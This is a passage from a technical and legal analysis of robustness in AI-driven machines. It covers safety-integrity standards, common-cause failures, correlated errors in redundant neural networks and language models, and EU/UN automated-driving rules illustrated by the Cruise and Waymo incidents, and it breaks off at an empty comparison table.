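Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for treating robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults. They give the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded to raise margins without any of them malfunctioning. Two delivery robots that keep giving way to each other could similarly block a pavement indefinitely, and a spare computer in each would not prevent this. The criticism is fair of the remedies the Act suggests, but paragraph 4 mentions interaction with other systems, and recital 75 includes "unexpected situations". An authority could use that wording against a provider that tested its robots only one at a time.

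### Failure-rate targets in safety engineering

Safety engineers decide how rare a failure must be based on the harm it could cause. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, divides safety functions, such as stopping a robot when somebody enters its work area, into four *safety integrity levels* (SIL). ISO 13849, for the control systems of machinery, uses *performance levels* (PL) from a to e. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, uses *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASIL) from A to D. The table shows the failure rates for functions that operate continuously or often.

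| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | ISO 26262 (hardware only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a | – |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b and c | – |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d | – |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e | ASIL B and C |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – | ASIL D: below 10⁻⁸ |

A carmaker derives the ASIL from three estimates: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily people can avoid the harm. A human override can lower the ASIL through the last estimate, called *controllability*. For a steering fault that could kill on a motorway, the function needs ASIL D if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could keep control, but only ASIL B if at least 99 per cent could. A driverless car gets no such reduction, since nobody is at the wheel. Given the research on takeover times, a Level 3 car whose driver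 may look away deserves little reduction for sudden faults either.

For large aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition may occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Regulators derived this limit from accident statistics. Historically, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves one per billion hours for each.

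These rates apply mainly to hardware that fails at random, as when a relay sticks or a chip burns out. Software does not wear out, but its bugs are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the right input triggers them, so the standards mostly set requirements for how people develop it. A higher level requires stricter reviews, more thorough tests and more independent checks, on the assumption that these leave fewer bugs. A neural network counts as software, but many of the usual methods do not work on it, because nobody can review a million learned weights like lines of code. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

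### Channels, votes and reduced operation

A *channel* is a complete path from sensing to action, such as a laser scanner, the computer that reads it and the relay that cuts a robot's power. The designers of a robot with two channels have to decide whether either channel can stop the robot alone or both must signal a stop. If either can stop it, the robot can still stop when one scanner fails, but a false alarm from either scanner also stops the work. Requiring both signals makes false alarms rare, but a single failed scanner can then let the robot hit somebody.

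A machine with three channels and a majority vote can keep operating when one channel is faulty, which is why fail-operational designs often use three. The component that counts the votes can also fail, so engineers keep it as simple as they can.

Two channels are enough if the machine can reach a safe state without knowing which channel is wrong. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no such state, but Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two systems from the 1980s that did. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If they kept disagreeing, the system disconnected and the crew had to land using backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two signalling programs turned the signals red.

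The A310 and the Swedish railways used *diverse* channels, which do the same job in different ways so that one design mistake is less likely to affect both. Sensors can be diverse too. For example, a radar can still work when low sun blinds a camera, and a camera can clearly see a stationary object that a radar may have trouble detecting.

*Graceful degradation* means that a machine continues with reduced performance after losing a part. Suppose a car loses its long-range sensor and can see only 60 metres ahead. If its brakes respond in 0.3 seconds and slow it at 7 m/s², it can stop within that distance from 97 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it has to slow to 83 km/h. If the traffic behind it can adjust, the car can continue safely at that speed, which gives it time to find a better place to stop.

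### How a shared cause undoes redundancy

Redundancy is attractive because small probabilities become tiny when multiplied. Suppose each of two channels fails once per 10,000 hours on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or once per 100 million hours. Two channels that are individually too unreliable for SIL 1 have apparently come within reach of ASIL D.

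Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, a flooded compartment or the same bug. These *common-cause failures* occur at a rate of

0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or once per 100,000 hours. The pair now fails a thousand times as often as the first calculation promised, and is only ten times better than a single channel. Independent double failures make up about a thousandth of the total. A third channel would therefore be a waste of money if the same cause disables it too, and a separate power supply would help much more. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

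The first calculation also assumes that somebody notices a failed channel at once. If mechanics test the backup only every 1,000 hours and its faults stay hidden until then, the backup will already be broken in about 5 per cent of main-channel failures. The pair then fails roughly once per 200,000 hours, even without common-cause failures. Redundant machines therefore need to test themselves, and ideally should not start work with a broken backup.

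### Three billion hours without a failure

A manufacturer might prefer to avoid these assumptions and test the complete system. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, the manufacturer has to test for so long that a system at the limit would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a failure. That requires

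*t* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

Demonstrating a rate of one dangerous failure per billion hours would take about three billion hours (342,000 years) of operation without a dangerous failure. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would need more than eight years to reach that total. Their software could not receive any update that might affect safety during that time, a restriction few carmakers would accept.

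Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similarly discouraging result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. They also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding just the last bug whose removal was needed to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend continued.

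Voting between several programs does not avoid the problem. In their example, three versions of a program run once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, a majority vote goes wrong about once per 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1 per cent. Joint failures are too rare for testers to find the true figure easily. If two versions failed together once per ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

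Butler and Finelli accept that it is reasonable to treat physical faults as independent when the components sit in separate housings, have separate power supplies and are shielded from each other and their surroundings. There is no comparable way to separate mistakes in people's reasoning.

More modest targets are more feasible to test. At the upper limit of SIL 2, one dangerous failure per million hours, three million hours are enough, and a thousand warehouse robots working around the clock would complete them in about four months. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the reliability one can justify scientifically is relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely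 to require it. He also warns that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is a good argument for measuring reliability wherever the target allows it, but it does not make it possible to verify the one-in-a-billion figure.

### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Programs had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on a million more.

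Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with only about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Four programmers made the mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from the two universities shared such faults, so a common teacher cannot explain them. More likely, some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people make mistakes in the same parts. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable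 than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They used the original specification and admitted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents based on models from several companies. There were again more joint failures than expected, 429 compared with about 115 if the programs had failed independently. Many came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

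Ron and colleagues also found that voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million tests, while groups of three that voted failed an average of 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. Redundancy thus removed about two-thirds of the failures on average, which is useful but far short of the reduction one would calculate by multiplying the programs' failure probabilities.

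### Neural networks with the same mistakes

A neural network's errors depend on its input. Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 30 images a second and misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in individual images. If the misses were random, the chance of missing a particular pedestrian ten times in a row would be 10⁻²⁰, so detection would be delayed by a fraction of a second at most. But if the detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred because of an unusual costume, it may miss that person in every image until the car hits them. The accuracy figure in the instructions for use would be the same in both cases. Adding a second copy of the same network would not help, because it would miss the same person.

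Different networks provide better redundancy than copies of one network, but they still make many of the same errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measures how strongly the errors of two image classifiers correlate, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both always fail together. For two networks with the same training data, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. Separate training data reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the network design had almost no effect. Training networks specifically to avoid each other's errors reduced the correlation further, but when the training pushed strongly for this, the networks also became much less accurate.

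If each network fails with a small probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, both fail with a probability of about

ρ*p* + *p*².

This has the same form as the common-cause calculation, except that the correlation replaces the shared tenth. The table shows the results for two networks that each fail once in 10,000 uses.

| Correlation | Both fail | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | once in 100 million uses | 10,000 times |
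| 0.01 | once in 990,000 | 99 times |
| 0.1 | once in 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | once in 40,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | once in 16,700 | 1.7 times |

The last row is typical of networks given the same images. The measurements come from small networks that misclassified about 10 to 30 per cent of handwritten letters and tiny photographs, so the correlation in a good driving system could be quite different. A manufacturer would have to measure it, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. They estimate that a direct test of whether a car's vision is safer than human drivers needs at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent networks would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 raises it to 37 billion.

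Newer detectors show the same pattern in a more realistic setting. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) used a driving simulator to count the objects that every detector got wrong, either by missing a real object or by reporting one that was not there. One model was wrong about 19.4 per cent of objects. Five different models were all wrong about only 4.4 per cent, but five independent detectors with the first one's error rate would all have been wrong about roughly 0.03 per cent. Combining similar models helped less. Two versions from the YOLO family were both wrong about 15 per cent of objects or so, compared with 7 per cent for the best pair of unrelated models.

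A correct output from one of the five models helps only if the car can identify which model is right. Nagao and Machida also scored the combined output on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1. A single model scored 0.52. Requiring at least half the models to agree raised the score to 0.61 with four models, but adding a fifth lowered it to 0.56. Requiring all five to agree gave 0.41. For emergency braking, a better rule might be to respond when any detector reports an obstacle, though this would cause more false alarms.

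Language models, which some robots now use for planning, also often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, several times the usual figure for people. These results come from text tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often two robot planners would cause the same collision.

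*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. This is more worrying for the long run because, if it also holds for perception, better networks will fail less often but a second network will add less protection than it does today.

### Hazards without a fault

A missed costume is not a fault in the traditional sense, because every component works as designed. Carmakers have a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation, as when low sun blinds a working camera, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera, fall under ISO 26262.

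An engineer using ISO 21448 looks for *functional insufficiencies*, such as a camera's limited contrast, and for *triggering conditions* that make them dangerous, such as low sun on a wet road. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Engineers can reduce known hazards by improving the function or excluding the triggering conditions from the operational design domain. They have to search for unknown hazards with simulations, road tests and data from cars in use until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

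In the Tempe crash, for example, the car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, but its software never recognised her as a pedestrian. An analysis of hardware failures would probably have missed this weakness, but a systematic search for triggering conditions should have included people who cross the road away from a crossing.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on both standards. Its most useful addition is to treat data as part of the safety design. The manufacturer has to specify what the training and test data must contain, check for gaps, and trace dangerous outputs back to weaknesses in the data or the model. It must also combine this evidence in a structured safety argument and keep checking that argument after the cars are on the road. In the case of the pedestrian in costume, the manufacturer would have to check before release whether the data contain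 enough people with unusual outlines.

For other machines, ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, into requirements. The report classifies an AI component by its role and by how well existing safety methods can deal with it. A warehouse robot's route planner is an easy case if a separate laser scanner can always stop the robot, while a neural network that alone decides when to stop for a person is a hard one. According to the report, nobody has yet identified sufficient measures for some technologies.

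These documents add a method for finding the inputs on which several channels would fail together, but none of them gives a failure rate for a neural network. ISO 21448 leaves manufacturers to set their own criterion for acceptable risk, for example by comparison with human drivers, so very low failure rates remain hard to prove. Whether following the documents also creates a legal presumption of conformity is a separate question.

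### Why different sensors still help

The evidence is strong that the networks' errors are not independent, but it is weaker evidence against redundancy, because almost all the networks that failed together had received the same input. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained five networks on three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, giving each network a view from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors fell to about 0.25. Individually the networks were right 70 to 82 per cent of the time, but at least one of the five was right in 97 per cent of cases.

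The errors of a camera, a radar and a laser scanner may well be less correlated than those from five angles on a digit, because the sensors measure different physical properties, but the digit experiment cannot show by how much. Designers also have to keep the channels separate, because if one network fuses the data from all three sensors before anything else uses them, an error in that network affects everything downstream. Moving a sensor slightly is not enough to prevent shared errors. When Nagao and Machida fed one model from five cameras mounted up to 1.2 metres apart, all five results were wrong for 9.7 per cent of objects, about twice the share with five different models and a single camera.

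A neural network is probably best paired with a second channel so simple that it might contain no design faults. The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that engineers can then multiply the probability that the network fails on a given demand by the probability that the simple channel has any design fault, without assuming that two complex programs fail independently. This works because whether the simple channel has a fault does not depend on how difficult the input is. If the network fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple channel has a design fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million.

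This approach has limits. Engineers have to justify the 1 per cent figure by verifying the simple program, which they can do for a rule such as "stop if anything solid is within two metres" but not for a second neural network. The scanner's hardware can still fail, and the rule itself can be wrong. If the robot needs three metres to stop, a two-metre limit will not protect a worker, even if the program runs flawlessly.

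A provider that relies on redundancy to comply with Article 15 should therefore list what its channels share, including power, sensors, training data and specification, and report how often they failed together in tests on difficult inputs. On that basis, a provider could make a convincing case for a camera network paired with an independently powered laser scanner, but not for three networks that share one camera and the same training data.

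## Road vehicles: takeover, remote help and automatic stopping

A self-driving car will eventually meet a situation it cannot handle, such as fog, roadworks that cover the lane markings, or a sensor failure. A person in the car may then take over, someone in a control room may help, or the car may stop by itself. What has to happen depends on the rules for *type-approval*, the approval a vehicle model needs before its maker can sell it. Many of these rules are UN regulations, which a forum in Geneva called WP.29 writes under a 1958 treaty that the EU has joined.

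### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 has allowed up to 130 km/h. These are Level 3 systems, so *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, is wrong to group the regulation with driver assistance.

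When the system can no longer continue, it issues a takeover request. For a problem known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event or a failure, the request must come as soon as the system detects it. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and the warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts to stop by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless the failure is severe. It brakes with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

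After a takeover request, the system must wait at least ten seconds before it begins an automatic stop. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in that time and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it has to issue the request at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway. This is easy with a digital map. But a map does not show a mattress that has just fallen off a lorry, and if the car's sensors detect it at 150 metres, the driver does not have ten seconds to respond. Rather than relying on the driver in such cases, Regulation 157 requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

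Ten seconds is a reasonable choice for the other cases. It falls within the range researchers recommend, although drivers in the Gothenburg road experiment needed longer to return their full attention to the road. The automatic stop is less convincing because a basic system stops in its own lane, which on a motorway can leave a stationary car in front of fast traffic. Systems that can change lanes may be able to reach the hard shoulder.

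Drivers can also take over without a request, by steering or braking. The steering input has to exceed a threshold, so that a knee against the wheel does not switch the system off. Regulation 157 allows the system to weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. However, the system could be wrong about the collision and block a driver who has seen something it missed.

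The car must also check that the driver can respond. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and must have shown at least two signs of being awake, such as blinking or moving, within the last 30 seconds. Films and other entertainment on the car's built-in screens stop when the takeover request starts.

### Vehicles without a driver

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for vehicles that need no driver while they drive themselves. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a defined area (such as robotaxis) or between fixed points (such as lorries running between two depots), as well as automated valet parking.

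A robotaxi at the edge of its operational design domain cannot request a human takeover, so it must slow down, again normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stop in the safest possible place. This stopped state is the *minimal risk condition*, which newer rules call the mitigated risk condition. The vehicle may drive on only after a person on board, a person in a control room or the vehicle's self-checks alone have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

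Passengers must still be able to request a stop. A *remote intervention operator* can also order a stop, confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, or ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h, but may not drive the vehicle. The driving system carries out all these requests, so a stop request has no separate signal path unless the manufacturer adds one.

The regulation is more specific about reliability than Article 15 of the AI Act. It sets an indicative target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death, by the formula for testing without a failure. The target is far less strict than the one for aircraft systems, but a manufacturer still cannot demonstrate that it meets the target by testing a few prototypes.

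### Valet parking and the limit of 1,500

Until 2026, manufacturers could sell driverless vehicles in the EU only under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The cap limits the damage from a bad design, but it also slows the collection of evidence. A company that registered 1,500 robotaxis at the start of every year and ran each for ten hours a day would need almost three years to complete 30 million hours.

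*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting the production limit on valet parking systems, which drive a car from a drop-off point to a parking space and back. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then added these systems to the list for unlimited production, effective 22 June 2026. Robotaxis, shuttles and driverless lorries remain under the limit. According to a recital of the first regulation, the Commission is lifting the limit "starting with" valet parking, so other uses will probably follow.

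Stopping is nearly always safe in automated parking, where the car may go no faster than 30 km/h. At that speed, a car that responds in 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops within about 7.5 metres. The rules can therefore be stricter than on the road, and they require the car to avoid all collisions with people or objects in its path. If it recognises damage or misuse, it must go straight to the minimal risk condition. It does not have to stop if a brief error in its estimated position only makes it seem to have left the car park.

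Two of the approval tests cover human override. In one, somebody outside the car overrides or deactivates it while it is moving. In the other, somebody inside uses the controls, and the car must continue "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". A passenger who grabs the steering wheel may therefore gain control in one model but not in another. This is defensible at walking pace, since a child in the back seat could also reach for the controls, but the result of an override should be easier to predict.

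### UN Regulation 185

UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving, with or without a person who can take over, in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026, along with a parallel text for countries such as the United States that do not use the 1958 treaty's approval system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

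The regulation is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month.

Even then, manufacturers cannot use Regulation 185 for unlimited sales in the EU until the Commission adds it to the list of approval requirements in Regulation (EU) 2018/858. Inside Global Tech expects this soon after adoption. The Commission took longer with UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, adding it to the list in June 2026, 19 months after the EU published its text. Since July 2026, the Commission has had a duty to take the AI Act's requirements into account, which WP.29 does not share. The Commission adopted its valet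 parking rules before that duty began to apply, so Regulation 185 may be its first major test for cars.

#### Handing over and stopping

The draft UNECE regulation's basic standard is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The regulation separates features that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). The same car could have both, for example a motorway function that may ask its driver to take over and a parking function that never does.

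A system with a fallback user hands over control through a *deactivation procedure*. Regulation 157 lets the driver end the automation by taking the controls, but Regulation 185 puts more weight on whether the person is "suitably engaged". The car checks whether the person is touching the steering wheel and looking at "the driving task relevant area". If it cannot complete a handover it has started, it must fall back to the mitigated risk condition.

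The gaze check may be too easy to pass. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online register of vehicle regulations, records a proposal for the accompanying guidance that would define the area where a driver's gaze counts. The area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and for some features looking at just one zone could be enough. In the Gothenburg experiment, the takeover request drew most drivers' eyes to the instrument display. A driver who holds the wheel and stares at a countdown could therefore count as engaged without having looked at the road.

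When an automated driving feature leaves its operational design domain, it must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that SAE International proposed guidance to make this clear.

The manufacturer has to show how the system detects and handles failures. Regulation 157 already mentions several acceptable designs, such as continuing with part of the system, switching to a redundant system or removing the automated function. The parallel global text for Regulation 185 takes a similar approach. None of these designs is compulsory, so Regulation 185 lets the manufacturer choose between fail-safe and fail-operational designs, much as Article 15 does.

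#### Arguments in place of fixed tests

The manufacturer proves all this mainly through a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The law firm Sidley calls it the "center of gravity" of the parallel global text in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car always stops safely when its main camera fails, and support this with results from simulations, test tracks and public roads. An authority also audits the company's safety management.

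According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the regulation relies more on these elements than on strict pass/fail criteria. This approach suits software because no fixed list of tests could cover every situation on the road, and a manufacturer could train its system to pass any list. But two authorities may judge the same argument differently, and under the treaty a country normally has to accept another country's approval. Guidance meant to reduce such differences is due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

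Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious events, including any failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. In a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that this category does not cover a car that stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic while stopping. For example, if a robotaxi stops just beyond a blind bend and nobody hits it, the authority may never hear of it, because the car did reach a mitigated risk condition.

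### What the October 2026 requests dispute

Within four months of the vote, governments were asking for changes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists requests from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, all about the moment of handover.

The most important request is that a car with too little time to hand over safely should skip the handover and stop by itself. The present text requires the automatic stop after a handover has failed, but by then the car may have spent several seconds trying to wake a driver who could not have helped. Another request would make the car end the handover procedure and stop if the driver is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out. Given the evidence on takeover times, both changes would be clear improvements.

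The same group wants to redefine "suitably engaged" to require that the user be in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. The user could look between several relevant areas instead of at only one, and would no longer have to hold the wheel. The car would also give up control gradually and could take it back if the vehicle became unsafe. A gradual handover would help a driver who grips the wheel too hard on waking, but it also creates a period in which neither the person nor the system is fully in command. The aviation standard F3269 avoids this by keeping exactly one controller in charge at all times.

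Two requested measures are already in Regulation 157: warnings that grow stronger, and the suspension of films and games when the handover begins. It is odd that the newer regulation needs amendments to match the older one on these points. A general rule gives manufacturers more freedom, but it can also omit specific protections that have proved useful.

The requests also show that the drafters have not fully settled whether the user or the system makes the final decision. The group wants the system to respond whenever a user asks to deactivate it. But for a feature without a fallback user, it also wants the handover to begin only if the system determines that the user is available to drive, so the system could respond by refusing. A passenger who has been drinking should not get the steering wheel just by asking, but a sober passenger wrongly assessed as unavailable because of a camera error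 would have no way to take control. Being able to stop the car would give both passengers some protection.

The United Kingdom's delegation found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no corresponding assessment, and some assessments have no corresponding requirement. It also asked what a car must do after it has stopped. Japan wants to discuss *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to trace after an accident. Engineers cannot identify which part failed if the system has no separate parts. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, warns against underestimating the demands on people who supervise these systems.

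None of this will change the rules quickly, because the group responsible for amendments first meets on 7 December 2026 and its final proposals are due by January 2029.

### Advice and driving from a distance

The UK paper on remote support, also in GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four activities. *Remote termination* disables the automated system until somebody lifts the order. *Remote fleet management* means watching the vehicles without driving them. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the vehicle information, such as "the road ahead is closed, go left", while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes over a data link.

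Delay matters far more for remote driving than for remote advice. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the control room and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car at 50 km/h travels more than four metres in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the remote driver reacts. If the connection breaks, nobody is driving, so the car still needs an automatic stop. An assistant advising a stationary car can take several seconds to respond without creating a new danger, provided the car is not blocking anyone.

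This difference explains why Regulation 2022/1426 lets remote staff confirm a manoeuvre but not drive. National traffic law can allow remote driving, as Germany's has on a trial basis since December 2025.

One person can advise many vehicles but drive only one at a time. In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then head of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. The company said it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each car needed help 3 per cent of the time, an assistant with 20 cars would be busy 60 per cent of the time. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each.

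These ratios work only if the cars need help at different times. If the share of cars that need help rises from 3 to 10 per cent, 20 cars keep two assistants fully occupied. If only one is on duty, the queue grows for as long as the share stays that high. Regulation 2022/1426 sets no maximum number of vehicles per person and no response time.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

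Cruise said in its recall notice to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was supposed to move off the road after a side collision, but it should have stayed where it was after running somebody over. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the woman's legs were in a side camera's view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not track them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

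The pull-over was itself the safety measure, and it worked as designed but relied on an incorrect assessment of the situation. A redundant computer running the same software would have done the same. The manoeuvre was also too quick for remote help. A car that reaches 12 km/h over six metres moves for perhaps three or four seconds, which is hardly enough time for a remote assistant to open the video and understand it.

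Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed it so that the car would stay put after more kinds of collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver by then, so ordinary road testing could easily have missed the flaw. The kind of search for dangerous combinations that ISO 21448 requires would have had a better chance of finding it.

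European rules might not have prevented the crash. Regulation 2022/1426 requires a vehicle to stop after an accident and aim for the minimal risk condition in the safest possible place, which a programmer could read as an instruction to pull over. Normal driving can resume only after the vehicle is confirmed to be in a safe state. Self-checks can be enough for this, but the Cruise car's own checks did not reveal the person underneath.

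The case also shows the limits of reporting by manufacturers. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. Regulation 185 would require a report of such a crash because of the injury, but the gap that SAE identified matters for the near misses that precede such crashes. If a car had pulled over in the same way and missed a person on the ground by half a metre, it would have reached its mitigated risk condition. In July 2026 the drafting group agreed to postpone the question of badly chosen stopping places until its next phase of work.

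### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco switched off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. Waymo reported a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that they had interpreted the junction correctly. So many requests arrived at once that they piled up, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

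This could happen without a fault in any car. Each one stopped to request advice as a precaution, which would have been harmless if only a few had done it. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, because one event used up the help that all the cars shared. The usual calculation for a single vehicle doesn't account for such events. If a junction is confusing only once in 10,000 crossings, a long wait for advice seems unimportant, but in a power cut hundreds of junctions become confusing at the same time.

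Here, more human involvement made things worse. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer human approvals to cross. That is reasonable for a manoeuvre the cars had mostly handled well, but a company could use the same argument to remove approvals simply because staff are expensive. An authority should ask for the results of past requests. If staff almost never disagreed with the car, the approval added little, but if they often did, the company needs more staff.

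Two of the October 2026 proposals address this problem. The United Kingdom suggested possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive. The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A useful plan would have to include people who can physically move the vehicles, because a power cut that disables traffic lights may also disable the data link.

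### How far the rules match Articles 14 and 15

The table compares what people can do under each set of rules with what the vehicle does by itself.

| Rules | Human intervention | Automatic fallback |
|---|---|---|
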